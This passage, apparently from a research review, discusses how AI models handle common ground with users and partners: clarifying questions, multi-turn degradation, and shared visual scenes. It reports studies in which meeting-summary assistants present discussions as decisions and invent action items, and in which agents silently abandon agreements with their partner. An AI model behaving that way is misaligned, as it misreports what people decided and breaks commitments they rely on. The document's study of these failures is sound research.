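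If the assistant marks the proposal as pending, it can wait to ask until just before the two plans diverge, because a wrong guess does no harm while both call for the same step. Suppose a question takes six seconds (0.1 minutes) and removing the shelves takes 15 minutes. By the earlier rule, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 1 − 0.1/15, or about 99.3 per cent, sure that the person agrees. "Panel now, or shelves first?" is a better question than "OK?", because a distracted person can say "yes" to "OK?" without knowing what they are agreeing to. If the person and the assistant stop for the night, the assistant has to save the proposal's status too, or it may treat a suggestion as a decision the next day.

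Programs that answer questions about recorded meetings sometimes turn suggestions into decisions. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in three such programs, based on GPT-5.2-chat, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, using 20 transcripts of product-design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions. A language model wrote up to 200 natural-sounding questions per transcript for each program, focusing on the kinds of question that had already produced errors. The same model, this time shown only the transcript, question and answer, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness. A score of 3 or less on either counted as a failure.

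The search found 1,049 failures. In 141 of them (13.4 per cent), the assistant presented something as decided when the participants had only discussed it. In another 109, it invented or embellished action items, for example by naming an owner or a deadline that nobody had assigned. In the largest category, with 286 failures, it confidently paraphrased ambiguous remarks.

The 13.4 per cent is a share of the failures, so it doesn't show how often assistants overstate decisions. Failures of all kinds made up 5.2 per cent of GPT-5.2-chat's answers, 10.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's and 15.3 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's. Multiplying these rates by each model's share of overstated decisions suggests that roughly 0.4, 1.8 and 1.9 per cent of their answers overstated a decision. These figures are probably too high for everyday use, because the search was designed to find failures.

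The strongest model was less prone to overstating decisions, which made up 8.5 per cent of its failures, but invented action items made up 15.8 per cent. Together, the two categories made up between 22 and 26 per cent of each model's failures. This combined share is safer to rely on than either figure alone, because a language model assigned the categories and they can overlap. For example, "we decided that Ann will do it" is both a decision and an action item.

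### Agreements that don't last until the action

A partner can also record an agreement correctly and then fail to act on it. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied this in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, using a game for two AI agents. The agents buy resources from a shared supply to complete private projects. A project might turn three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. In each round, each agent can send up to five messages, and then both submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests exceed the supply of any resource, both score nothing.

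Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games in every pairing, including each model with itself. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios in which each model, working alone with full information, had found the best joint outcome on the first attempt. In some scenarios, both agents could get everything they wanted. In the scenarios with the most conflict, the best joint score was half of what the two could have earned separately.

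| | Most conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with the best joint outcome, without talking | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Rounds with the best joint outcome, with talking | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Talking helped a great deal, but a large gap remained even when the agents' interests did not conflict. The agents asked for more than the supply in 15.7 per cent of all 2,880 rounds. A language model that read the transcripts judged that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 41.7 per cent of those failed rounds. Sometimes an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the agent then worked out a new purchase from scratch in its private reasoning, without mentioning its proposal.

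To test whether the agents knew too little about each other's projects, Yao and colleagues showed both agents all the projects in 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The share of rounds in which the agents misjudged each other's situation fell from 37.5 to 1.0 per cent. Abandoned agreements hardly changed, falling from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent, and the pair reached the best outcome in 50.0 per cent of rounds, compared with 52.9 per cent without the extra information.

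Some of this may not be a failure of common ground. Each agent was collecting points for its own projects, so the two may never have had a joint goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense. The scenarios also had several best outcomes, some favouring one agent and some the other, so an agent had a reason to hold out for the one it preferred. Some of the broken agreements seem to fit this explanation, because an agent switched to a purchase that would have earned it more. Cases where an agent's reasoning ignored its own proposal look more like lapses. The study doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of case, and the judge's labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers.

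The agents reached the best outcome at least once in 81.7 per cent of games, and they usually did better in the round after one in which they overspent. The models were also not the strongest of their time. Still, the agents often had what SharedPlans calls a recipe and then didn't follow it. The results suggest that, just before acting, an agent should look up what it has agreed to and compare its planned action with that entry.

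### Keeping up with the work

People working together also have to notice how the task is going, and should need less talk as they get used to each other. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* measures whether this happens between a person and an AI model. One partner, the Helper, sees a pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and must recreate the pattern from the Helper's typed instructions. Each pair does a practice puzzle, then four more that use the same pieces in new arrangements.

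Forty people did this with GPT-4.1, half of them as Helper and half as Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's progress with each message. The researchers looked at three things:

- Situation awareness, or how well the partners knew the current state of the puzzle. Pairs solved clearly more puzzles when the Helper could see the Worker's progress.
- Learning. Pairs did not become more accurate from one puzzle to the next, with or without the picture, although they could have learned that 20 of the pieces never mattered.
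- Efficiency. Human Helpers used fewer words over time when they had the picture, but GPT-4.1 as Helper did not. It went on writing phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" where people soon wrote "the checkerboard".

In earlier studies of human pairs, people who couldn't see each other's work made up for it by checking more. Here, the pairs without the picture checked less, asking fewer clarifying questions and making fewer corrections than the pairs who had it. In one exchange, a Worker asked "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the Worker's progress and went on to the next piece, when it could have asked the Worker to describe the board. After a few answers like that, people may well have stopped asking.

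This study had no human pairs, so its comparison with people relies on those earlier studies. With only ten people in each combination of role and view, it could also have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. It tested only GPT-4.1, which newer models have long since surpassed, so its lasting value is probably its method. The puzzle shows whether the pieces end up in the right place, whereas GPT-4.1 would have scored well on a test that counted only polite confirmations.

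Corrections did not always carry over from one puzzle to the next. One person told GPT-4.1 to place a cream piece with horizontal lines, and then to rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle the person asked for the same piece, got it unrotated, and had to repeat the correction. The researchers treat this as a forgotten repair, though the model could reasonably have thought the rotation applied only to the earlier pattern. If it had recorded the correction, it could have asked whether to rotate the piece again.

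## Do chat models build common ground or presume it?

A partner presumes common ground when it continues without checking that the two understand each other, as GPT-4.1 did in the puzzle study when it couldn't see the Worker's board. People also presume a lot in conversation, so one such exchange proves little. Researchers have therefore compared how often people and models check, and measured what happens when a model doesn't check.

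### Two replies at the same point

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) makes a fair comparison between people and a model by putting both at the same points in the same conversations. It uses 100 conversations from each of three collections. In each conversation, one person played an expert: a supporter listening to someone in distress, a teacher giving an English lesson by chat, or a persuader asking for a donation. For every expert message, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 all the earlier messages and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist, and had it write the next one. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both versions.

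They counted three acts. A clarifying question concerns something the partner has already said ("Do you mean your boss?"). A follow-up question asks for more, which implies that the speaker has understood so far ("Are you happy about the new position?"). One way to tell them apart is to add "OK" in front, which sounds natural before a follow-up question but awkward before a clarifying one. The third act is an acknowledgement, such as "I see". The table gives the percentage of messages that contained each act.

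| Conversation | Follow-up: people / GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgement: people / GPT-3.5 | Clarifying: people / GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0 |
| English lessons | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0 |

Shaikh and colleagues found an average of 77.5 per cent fewer grounding acts in model replies than in human ones, but the evidence for this gap is uneven. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers. The researchers also counted an acknowledgement only if the message did nothing else, so a long reply that began "I can understand why that would make you feel down" didn't qualify. Part of the gap in acknowledgements therefore reflects the length of the model's replies. The near-absence of clarifying questions is harder to dismiss, though people didn't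 ask many either.

GPT-3.5 also chose different moments from the experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, its agreement with them was about 0.11 for follow-ups and close to 0 for clarifying questions. When a second group of people did the emotional-support task, agreement between people was 0.36 for follow-ups and 0.48 for clarifying questions. People often disagree about when to ask, too, so no test can treat one person's choice as the only right one.

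Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions did not fix its timing. In the support conversations, its follow-ups rose from 11 to 42 per cent of messages, compared with 28 per cent for people. Its agreement with the experts on when to ask follow-ups improved to 0.26, but the timing of the few clarifying questions it now asked matched theirs no better than chance.

Besides asking questions, a dialogue partner has to respond properly when the other person corrects something. Biswesh Mohapatra and colleagues tested this in 2024 on models of different sizes and found that models trained on more text handled grounding better.

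### What preference training did

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. It learns first from a large body of text, then from example instructions and answers, and finally from preference training, which pushes it towards the kinds of reply that raters prefer. Shaikh and colleagues repeated the last two stages on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and saved ten versions during each. Agreement with the human experts showed no trend while the model was learning from example answers, but it fell steadily for all three acts during preference training, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89.

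The effect on how often the model used grounding acts was smaller and less consistent. Follow-ups fell from 20 to 16 per cent of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12 to 19 per cent. In a separate set of Llama models that other researchers had trained on human ratings, preference training lowered the rate of grounding acts by 7 or 12 per cent, depending on the method, and agreement with the experts by about 40 per cent. Preference training therefore seems to have mainly damaged the timing of grounding acts.

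The preference data may explain this. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic set used for Mistral, 13.8 per cent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. The difference is modest, but a model trained on many thousands of such pairs can learn from it to ask fewer questions.

### Logs of real chats

Experts in those conversations were supposed to draw the other person out, which is not what most people want from a chatbot. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, turned to logs of ordinary use. Two sets, WildChat and Bing Chat, record people talking to OpenAI models. The third, MultiWOZ, records people talking to another person who plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn, and its labels matched those of human annotators reasonably well. The labels fall into three groups, according to what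 the act suggests about how the conversation is going:

- Advancing acts suggest that it is going well. They include acknowledgements, follow-up questions and simply taking the expected next turn.
- Ambiguous acts guard against possible trouble. They include clarifying, and also over-responding, which means giving more than the partner asked for in case it is useful.
- Addressing acts deal with a failure. The user corrects the assistant ("I meant JavaScript, not Python"), restates the request, or gives up and starts again with the same request.

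| Share of turns | Chats with a model | Chats with a person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users correcting or restating | 23% | 7% |
| Users clarifying | 6% | 3% |
| Assistants clarifying | 2% | 2% |
| Assistants over-responding | 45% | 5% |

The study's headline finding, that people clarify three times as often as models, compares users with assistants. In the table, the people who played assistants clarified no more often than the models did. Their bookings may have left less to clarify, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that the datasets are hard to compare directly. The differences in the other rows are larger. Where a human assistant asked or waited, a model usually covered several possibilities in one long reply, and its users then had to do more of the correcting. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, compared with 1.7 times as many as human assistants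 did.

Failures in a conversation tended to be followed by more failures. In WildChat, the chance that a user's first reaction would address a failure was 12 per cent. If it did, the chance that the next one would too was 30 per cent. In Bing Chat, the chance rose from 8 to 32 per cent. The early failure may not have caused the later ones, since a difficult request or a demanding user would produce the same pattern. But a correction is still a practical warning sign, because a user who has corrected the assistant once is much more likely than others to need to do so again.

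### A benchmark for taking the initiative

The researchers built a test called Rifts from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. To choose the messages, they trained a small model to predict, from a message alone, how the user would continue after the assistant's reply. They kept the messages for which its prediction was correct and most confident. The right reply in the test is a clarifying question if the user went on to correct or clarify, and a follow-up question if the user went on to build on the answer. Otherwise, the assistant should just answer.

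Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from picking one of the three kinds of reply at random. They were right 96 per cent of the time when the message needed no question and 2 per cent of the time when it did. They hardly ever asked a question, and a model that never asked would score about 25 per cent, since the four kinds of message were about equally common.

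Shaikh and colleagues then used their predictor to decide when to add an instruction to ask. This raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested, from 24 to 54 per cent. The gain is less impressive than it sounds because the test messages were selected using similar predictors, trained on other parts of the same logs.

The scoring is also debatable. The test counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a message that needs a clarifying question, but a short list of causes with a note on when to see a doctor would serve many people well. The test shows what users of older GPT models did next, which isn't quite the same as what would have helped them. Some items are also out of date. One asks for a prediction of a football match, which the researchers class as impossible without live information, but an assistant that can search the web can now look that information up.

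### When the details arrive one at a time

Rifts scores only the first reply, but the harm from presuming shows up later, as the user adds details. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured it in more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. They took existing test questions, which state everything at once, and broke them into pieces. In one maths problem, the user first asks how much profit a friend, Josh, made on his house. Over the next turns, the user adds that Josh bought it for $80,000, spent $50,000 on repairs, and saw its value rise by 150 per cent. The model needs all of these details to work out that he made $70,000.

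GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one detail per turn, choosing one that fitted what the assistant had just said. The assistant could answer as often as it liked and got credit for its best attempt. Nobody told it that more details were coming. As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a list. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study:

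| Task | Original question | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Maths problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39 per cent when the details arrived gradually. They fell by only about 5 per cent when the details arrived as a list in a single message, so rewording the questions can't explain the larger drop. Missing information can't explain it either, because the model had all the details by the last turn.

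Most of the drop in performance came from the models becoming less consistent. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and measured aptitude, the score at the 90th percentile (roughly the best the model can do), and unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A model that solves a maths problem in seven runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, because its best runs succeed and its worst fail completely. Spreading the details over several turns lowered aptitude by 16 per cent and more than doubled unreliability.

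Failures usually fit the idea of false common ground, because the model answers too early and fills the gaps with assumptions. Asked about Josh's profit after two details, it would have to invent a selling price. The invented price then stays in the transcript beside the facts the user supplied, and the model builds on it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this account. It repeated the maths task but removed the model's earlier replies from its context. Performance partly recovered, and in the recovered cases the earlier replies had often confused the model.

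Removing the assistant's replies is a crude fix, though, because the user's replies can depend on them. If an assistant asks "The 60-millimetre ones?" and the user says "Yes", deleting the question makes the "Yes" impossible to interpret. A record of who said what, and whether the other accepted it, would let a model drop its own guesses and keep what both sides agreed on.

Models can also adopt a wrong suggestion from the user. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on medical questions, presenting the possible answers over several turns instead of all together. Accuracy and resistance to wrong suggestions fell by up to 30 per cent on average, and by as much as 65 per cent in some models. Models that first declined to answer were almost as likely to switch to a wrong suggestion as to a right one.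 A model that switches to a wrong suggestion has accepted what the user said when it should only have acknowledged it.

The simulated user never changes its mind, gives up or misunderstands, so Laban and colleagues think that losses in real use are larger. But a real person can answer a good question fully and may volunteer other details, whereas the simulated user reveals one detail per turn however well the assistant asks. The simulations therefore give little reward for asking, and the real loss could be smaller for a model that asks good questions.

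### What has changed since

The study tested models from 2025 and earlier. The committee that gave it an Outstanding Paper award, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), discussed this limitation in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* and judged that the conclusions still applied. A later test by Laban's team supports that judgement, at least up to early 2026. GPT-5 and other newer models had an average loss of 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python tasks improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20 per cent.

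The claim that models never ask has held up less well. *AM-Bench* (October 2026) gives coding agents tasks with parts of the instructions missing. When OpenAI's GPT-Sol had to filter bank transactions without knowing whose, it asked which company the user meant, where to put the output and what format to use. When it had the full instructions, it did the job without asking anything. These are single recorded runs, so they show that a late-2026 model can ask at the right moment, but not that it usually does. None of these studies gives a rate for the strongest models of late 2026. Of the older findings, the multi-turn loss is the most likely to still hold in part.

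### Friction on Claude.ai

Evidence from real conversations supports the same conclusion. For *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford study that used data from Anthropic, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations held on Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, from a vague request to a wrong answer, in 49.7 per cent of the conversations.

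| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| A vague request that the model then misread | 42.0% |
| The model alone, mostly through limits on what it could do | 38.6% |
| The user alone, nearly always through a vague request | 19.4% |

The first row, where the user left something out and the model guessed wrong, describes presumed common ground almost exactly. This happened in about one in five conversations overall. Requests were also typically vague, averaging 2.7 on a six-point scale of precision, so a model must be able to handle vague requests to serve its users well.

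Users did most of the work of resolving friction. They took an active step to get past it in 78.7 per cent of the conversations where it occurred. Half of the time they repaired the misunderstanding directly, by correcting the model or supplying what it lacked. The friction was productive in 67.1 per cent of cases where users tried to find out what was going on, for example by asking a clarifying question, and in 61.8 per cent of cases where they made a repair. Rewording the same request worked less well, and 40.4 per cent of attempts ended badly when users did so after removing an image.

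These figures may be inaccurate because a model applied all the labels and the Stanford researchers could not check them against the conversations. Anthropic gave them only totals for groups of conversations. They had tuned each label's instructions on ten conversations from WildChat, where accuracy began at 56 per cent, until the model got all ten right. Instructions tuned on so few cases will probably do worse on others. The ranking of users' moves also partly follows from the definition of "productive", which is friction that led to clarification, refinement or learning. That definition favours clarifying questions. Users may also tend to repair the misunderstandings that are easiest to fix.

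The study does not report how often Claude asked for clarification, and it leaves out agent products such as Claude Code. It also can't show whether models presume less now than they did when the WildChat conversations were collected. Wrong guesses about vague requests were still common in the spring of 2026, and Shao and colleagues counted them as the largest single source of friction.

### Why models presume

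One suspected cause is that developers train models mainly on single replies. According to Kamath and colleagues, training data mostly consist of plain text or one-turn exchanges, whereas people use the models over many turns. A clarifying question looks bad in a one-turn comparison because it contains no answer and the rater never sees how much better the second reply would have been. In their 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues suggested that raters who judge one reply at a time can agree on accuracy, relevance and clarity, and so favour replies that answer at once.

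Benchmarks have the same bias. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined 16 widely used benchmarks in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. Two trained coders, who agreed closely, scored each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on eight properties. Only two scored 2 for grounding: Rifts and the puzzle benchmark in which GPT-4.1 played Helper and Worker. Four scored 1 because they at least required a model to use information from earlier turns, and ten scored 0.

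Data from real conversations did not guarantee a better score. Chatbot Arena, where people chat with two models and pick the better one, scored 1 for grounding, but Arena-Hard, which uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, scored 0. The two best benchmarks also measure different things, since Rifts judges one reply and the puzzle follows a whole collaboration. The audit omits specialised tests such as ClarQ-LLM, which is about clarifying questions. But it covers the scores that developers most often compete on, and teaching a model to ask clarifying questions would not raise most of them.

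### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model, but this works unevenly. Warning models that details might come gradually raised scores in Laban and colleagues' simulations by about 1 per cent. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout on 15 medical, legal and technical requests each under four sets of instructions. An instruction to state assumptions and uncertainties, so that users could check the answer, raised Claude's score on that property from 0.42 to 2, the maximum, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33. Claude also scored higher for clarifying when a request was incomplete (0.58) than when it was complete (0.25). This is at best a hint that it adjusted its questions to the need, because there were only three complete requests per set of instructions.

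Other remedies change what the model reads. If the user's message repeats all the earlier details each time, scores recover by 15 to 20 per cent, though not to the level of a single complete message. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are capable enough but the interaction breaks down. They added a second program that uses past conversations to rewrite a vague message as a full instruction, which reduced the loss across various models. This builds common ground only if the user sees the rewritten message and can correct it. Otherwise, the second program is guessing the user's meaning in place of the chat model.

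A user can also do this by hand. Laban and colleagues advise people whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model for a list of everything they have requested, check it, and start a new conversation with that list.

CollabLLM, a training method that Shirley Wu and colleagues presented in 2025, rewards a model for replies that lead to good results several turns later. It estimates those results by having a simulated user continue the conversation from each possible reply. This removes the disadvantage that questions have when replies are compared on a single turn. On average, the method improved task results by 18.5 per cent and interactivity ratings by 46.3 per cent, as judged by language models. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6 per cent and the time they spent fell by 10.4 per cent.

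*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) builds its training method on the fact that a model is good at a task when it gets all the information at once. One copy of the model gets the complete request and acts as teacher. Another gets the same information over several turns and learns to respond as the teacher does. Small models trained this way reached between 92 and 100 per cent of their single-turn performance. The largest had 14 billion parameters, so it is not yet known whether the method works as well on the biggest models. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for correct answers and also for abstaining, which directly discourages answering too early.

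These methods don't all teach the same thing. A model can score well in the simulations by waiting to answer until the details arrive, without asking for them, because the simulated user always supplies the next one. A real user may not know that anything is missing, and then the model can only get the missing detail by asking or by stating an assumption.

### The case against more questions

Questions take the user's time, and too many are irritating. Shaikh and colleagues made this point in 2023 about an assistant that always checks, and their over-eager version of GPT-3.5 shows how easy it would be to build one. A question can also lead people to reveal private information that the task didn't need. Many people don't know what they want until they see a draft. On Claude.ai, users most often substantially reworked what the model wrote, so a quick attempt may have been more useful to them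 than a series of questions.

The objection holds for questions asked by default. Under the ask-or-act rule, a question about a birthday poem is seldom worth asking. Rifts already reflects this, since a model loses marks for asking unnecessary questions. The same rule addresses the privacy concern if the assistant asks only for details that would change what it does.

However, the case for drafting first is weaker with a model than between people. Two people can discard a bad draft and lose only a few minutes. The multi-turn experiments suggest that a model often can't, because its premature attempt stays in the transcript and distorts later ones. Drafting first may still be the better policy for short, self-contained jobs, provided that the assistant says what it has assumed and can later set the draft aside.

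Asking can also save time overall. The people who used CollabLLM finished sooner, even though the method encourages a model to find out what they want. Questions may be most useful in high-stakes tasks, where a mistake does more harm and one more turn adds relatively little to the conversation. On Claude.ai, conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones.

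An agent with access to the user's files can answer some of its own questions. In one run in *AM-Bench*, the model GLM-5.3 received the bank-transaction task without a goal. It first inspected what was there, then asked in one message for the three things it could not find out: the goal, what to deliver and what to do at the end.

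## Does seeing the same scene mean sharing it?

A chatbot that reads only text learns about the two blue mugs on the counter when somebody mentions them, while a system with a camera can see them. But seeing the same object as a partner does not guarantee common ground about it. The father and son in Clark's beach example were looking at the same shell, and one took it for a snail shell and the other for a conch. Researchers have tested whether vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, confuse what two people can both see with what they have established together.

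### Co-presence

Partners are co-present with something when they attend to it at the same time and each is aware that the other does. Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, treat co-presence as a shared basis of the kind Lewis described, which means people don't have to check whether each knows that the other knows, and so on.

Suppose Ann and Bob have each read in the late edition of a newspaper that tonight's film at the Roxy has changed. If they read the correction together, Ann can refer to the new film as "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight". If they read it separately and Bob doesn't know that Ann has seen it, he may think she means the film listed in the early edition.

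In Clark and Marshall's clearest example, Ann and Bob sit across a table with a candle between them. Both look at the candle, and each sees the other looking. To treat the candle as common ground, Ann relies on what she sees and on three assumptions:

- Simultaneity: she and Bob are looking at the candle and at each other at the same time.
- Attention: Bob is taking in what he is looking at.
- Rationality: Bob draws the same conclusions from the scene as she does.

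When her evidence is weaker, she has to assume more:

| Ann's evidence | What else she must assume |
|---|---|
| Both are looking at the candle now | nothing |
| The candle is in view, but Bob hasn't looked at it | he can find it |
| They looked at it together earlier | he remembers it |
| She mentioned a candle earlier | he understood her and remembers |
| She mentioned a candle and now refers to "the wick" | he also knows that candles have wicks |

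Even the first row isn't proof, because the assumptions are partly about Bob's mind. Clark and Marshall point out that he could be hypnotised or very short-sighted. Such problems are rare at a dinner table, and Ann can follow Bob's eyes. But a person in front of a camera usually can't tell which part of the picture a model has used, or whether it could read the label on a box. The model may also lack information about what the person has noticed.

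People looking at the same image can also fail to share an understanding of what it shows. In endoscopic surgery, a team works from a camera picture of the inside of the patient's body. *Dissecting Common Ground* analyses a case from a teaching hospital in which the participants had to sort out what someone was referring to in such a picture. Learners have to be able to recognise a structure before they can understand much from hearing it called "that".

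### Two maps that almost match

In the Map Task, a set of recorded conversations from 1991, two people each have a map with drawings of landmarks. The giver's map shows a route, and the follower has to draw the same route from the giver's spoken directions. Neither can see the other's map, and the maps were made to differ. Some landmarks appear on only one map, some have different names, and some appear twice on the giver's map but once on the follower's. The collection has 16 pairs of maps and 128 dialogues.

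In a simplified example, the giver's map has two parked vans and the follower's has only the lower one. The giver says "go to the parked van", meaning the upper one. The follower sees a van, says okay and heads for it. Both think they have understood each other until the follower's next move shows that they haven't.

In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) used GPT-5 to label what the speaker meant and what the listener understood for 13,077 expressions that refer to landmarks. GPT-5 read the dialogues along with a list of the landmarks on both maps. The partners had the same landmark in mind for 72.1 per cent of the expressions. Another 26.0 per cent were still unresolved, for example because the listener had asked for clarification or couldn't find the landmark. The partners had settled on different landmarks for only 1.8 per cent.

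Those misunderstandings were far more common for landmarks that appeared twice on the giver's map (12.0 per cent) than for landmarks that were identical on both maps (0.2 per cent). Partners could also lose an agreement they had reached. In one dialogue, the giver meant the lower of two vast meadows, but the follower found the upper one and described its position, and the giver accepted that meadow instead. Later the giver said "a vast meadow" again, meaning the lower one, and the follower couldn't locate it.

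### What the maps did to a model's judgement

*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026), by the same three researchers, turns these labels into a test. A model reads a dialogue with one expression marked and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the two partners currently understand it the same way. The correct answer is "no" for both misunderstandings and pending cases. The researchers varied how much of the dialogue and what information about the maps the model received.

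Their main model was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model released for anyone to run. The table shows its results when it had all the dialogue up to the end of the current stretch of the route. The macro-F1 score measures both how many cases of each answer the model finds and how often it is right when it gives that answer, with "yes" and "no" given equal weight. A program that always answered "yes" would be right 72 per cent of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about .42.

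| What the model had besides the dialogue | Macro-F1 | Shared expressions it recognised | Mismatches it recognised | How often it said "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .591 | 59.0% | 67.7% | 51.5% |
| Both maps | .671 | 82.2% | 51.8% | 72.7% |
| A list of the landmark names on each map | .636 | 75.6% | 53.3% | 67.5% |
| A written description of how the maps differ | .668 | 81.0% | 52.8% | 71.6% |
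| Blank grey images | .407 | 22.0% | 91.0% | 18.4% |
| Maps from an unrelated pair | .402 | 22.2% | 88.4% | 19.3% |

The maps improved the overall score, but they made the model worse at detecting when the partners did not yet understand each other. With the maps, it recognised about 2,200 more of the shared expressions but missed about 580 more of the mismatches. Judging from these figures, its "yes" answers were right about 83 per cent of the time without the maps and 82 per cent with them. An assistant that acted on every "yes" would therefore act far more often with the maps, but each action would be no more likely to be right.

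The last four rows help explain the change. Blank images and maps from an unrelated pair both made the model answer "no" more often, so the shift toward "yes" depends on landmarks that the partners are talking about. A written list of names produced most of the shift, so the picture format is not the main cause. Even with a written description of exactly how the maps differ, the model missed nearly half of the mismatches.

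Li and colleagues conclude that the model confuses what the partners could share with what they have come to share. The controls support this explanation but do not measure the effect precisely. Irrelevant pictures lowered the model's rate of "yes" answers far below the 51.5 per cent it gave with the dialogue alone, so they were not neutral, and the written descriptions left out most of the layout.

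With the maps, the model said "yes" about as often as it should have (72.7 per cent of the time, against a correct rate of 72.1), but many of those answers were wrong, and it was confident in them. On mismatches, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from .235 without the maps to .403 with both, and to about .5 with only one.

Most of the model's lost accuracy was on pending cases, where it fell from 69.1 to 52.3 per cent. On true misunderstandings it fell from 47.3 to 45.6 per cent, which could be chance because there were only 239 of them. With only the follower's map, accuracy on misunderstandings dropped to 25.5 per cent. The second map may help because it shows the model that there are two vans. Treating a pending expression as shared is the mistake the bookcase assistant would make if it recorded "back panel last" as agreed before the person had answered.

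The maps also seem to have made the model rely less on the conversation. Giving it the longest stretch of dialogue instead of the shortest raised its score by .152 without the maps and by .078 with both maps.

### How far the result extends

Li and colleagues chose models that would fit on a single graphics processor, so all five were small (2 to 12 billion parameters). Like Qwen3-VL-8B, three of the others said "yes" more often with the maps, though one of them, Gemma-3-12B, said "no" to nearly everything with or without them. Qwen3-VL-4B said "yes" less often with the maps, falling from 36.8 to 22.5 per cent. The models had to give a one-word answer without reasoning first, and they could only listen in, so they could not ask which van the giver meant.

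The labels suggest that a larger model can do much better. GPT-5 produced them from the dialogues and the landmark lists, and a researcher who checked 504 of them by hand found no error in 94.4 per cent. The comparison is loose because GPT-5 had detailed step-by-step instructions, which the small models did not, and a written list in place of the drawings. GPT-5 also made a version of the same mistake. In one dialogue, the giver mistook the finish for the starting point, and GPT-5 missed the confusion even though it lasted almost half the conversation. Li and colleagues think this was partly because GPT-5 had information about both maps and so overestimated how much each partner knew.

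Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, had two copies of GPT-4o play a simplified version of the game, in which one copy sees a grid with obstacles and directs the other, which can move but can't see the grid. The pair reached the destination in 55 of 100 games. GPT-4o is an old model, so this result is weak evidence of how well current models would do. A list of instructions aimed at common failures, such as repeating a move that had already failed, raised average success across this and three other puzzles from 60.5 to 70.5 per cent.

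### Naming baskets with a partner

In the 1986 tangram experiment, pairs of people turned long descriptions of odd figures into short shared names. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the set-up with photographs of baskets, which have no obvious individual names. In each of four rounds, a director described 12 baskets by typed chat, and a matcher had to pick them out of a slightly larger set and put them in the right order. The 89 pairs covered all four combinations of people and GPT-5.2 as director and matcher.

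| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change over the next three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | 80% | rose to over 90% |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | fell to 77% |
| GPT-5.2 and person | 17 | 85% | fell by about 15 points a round |
| Person and GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | no improvement |

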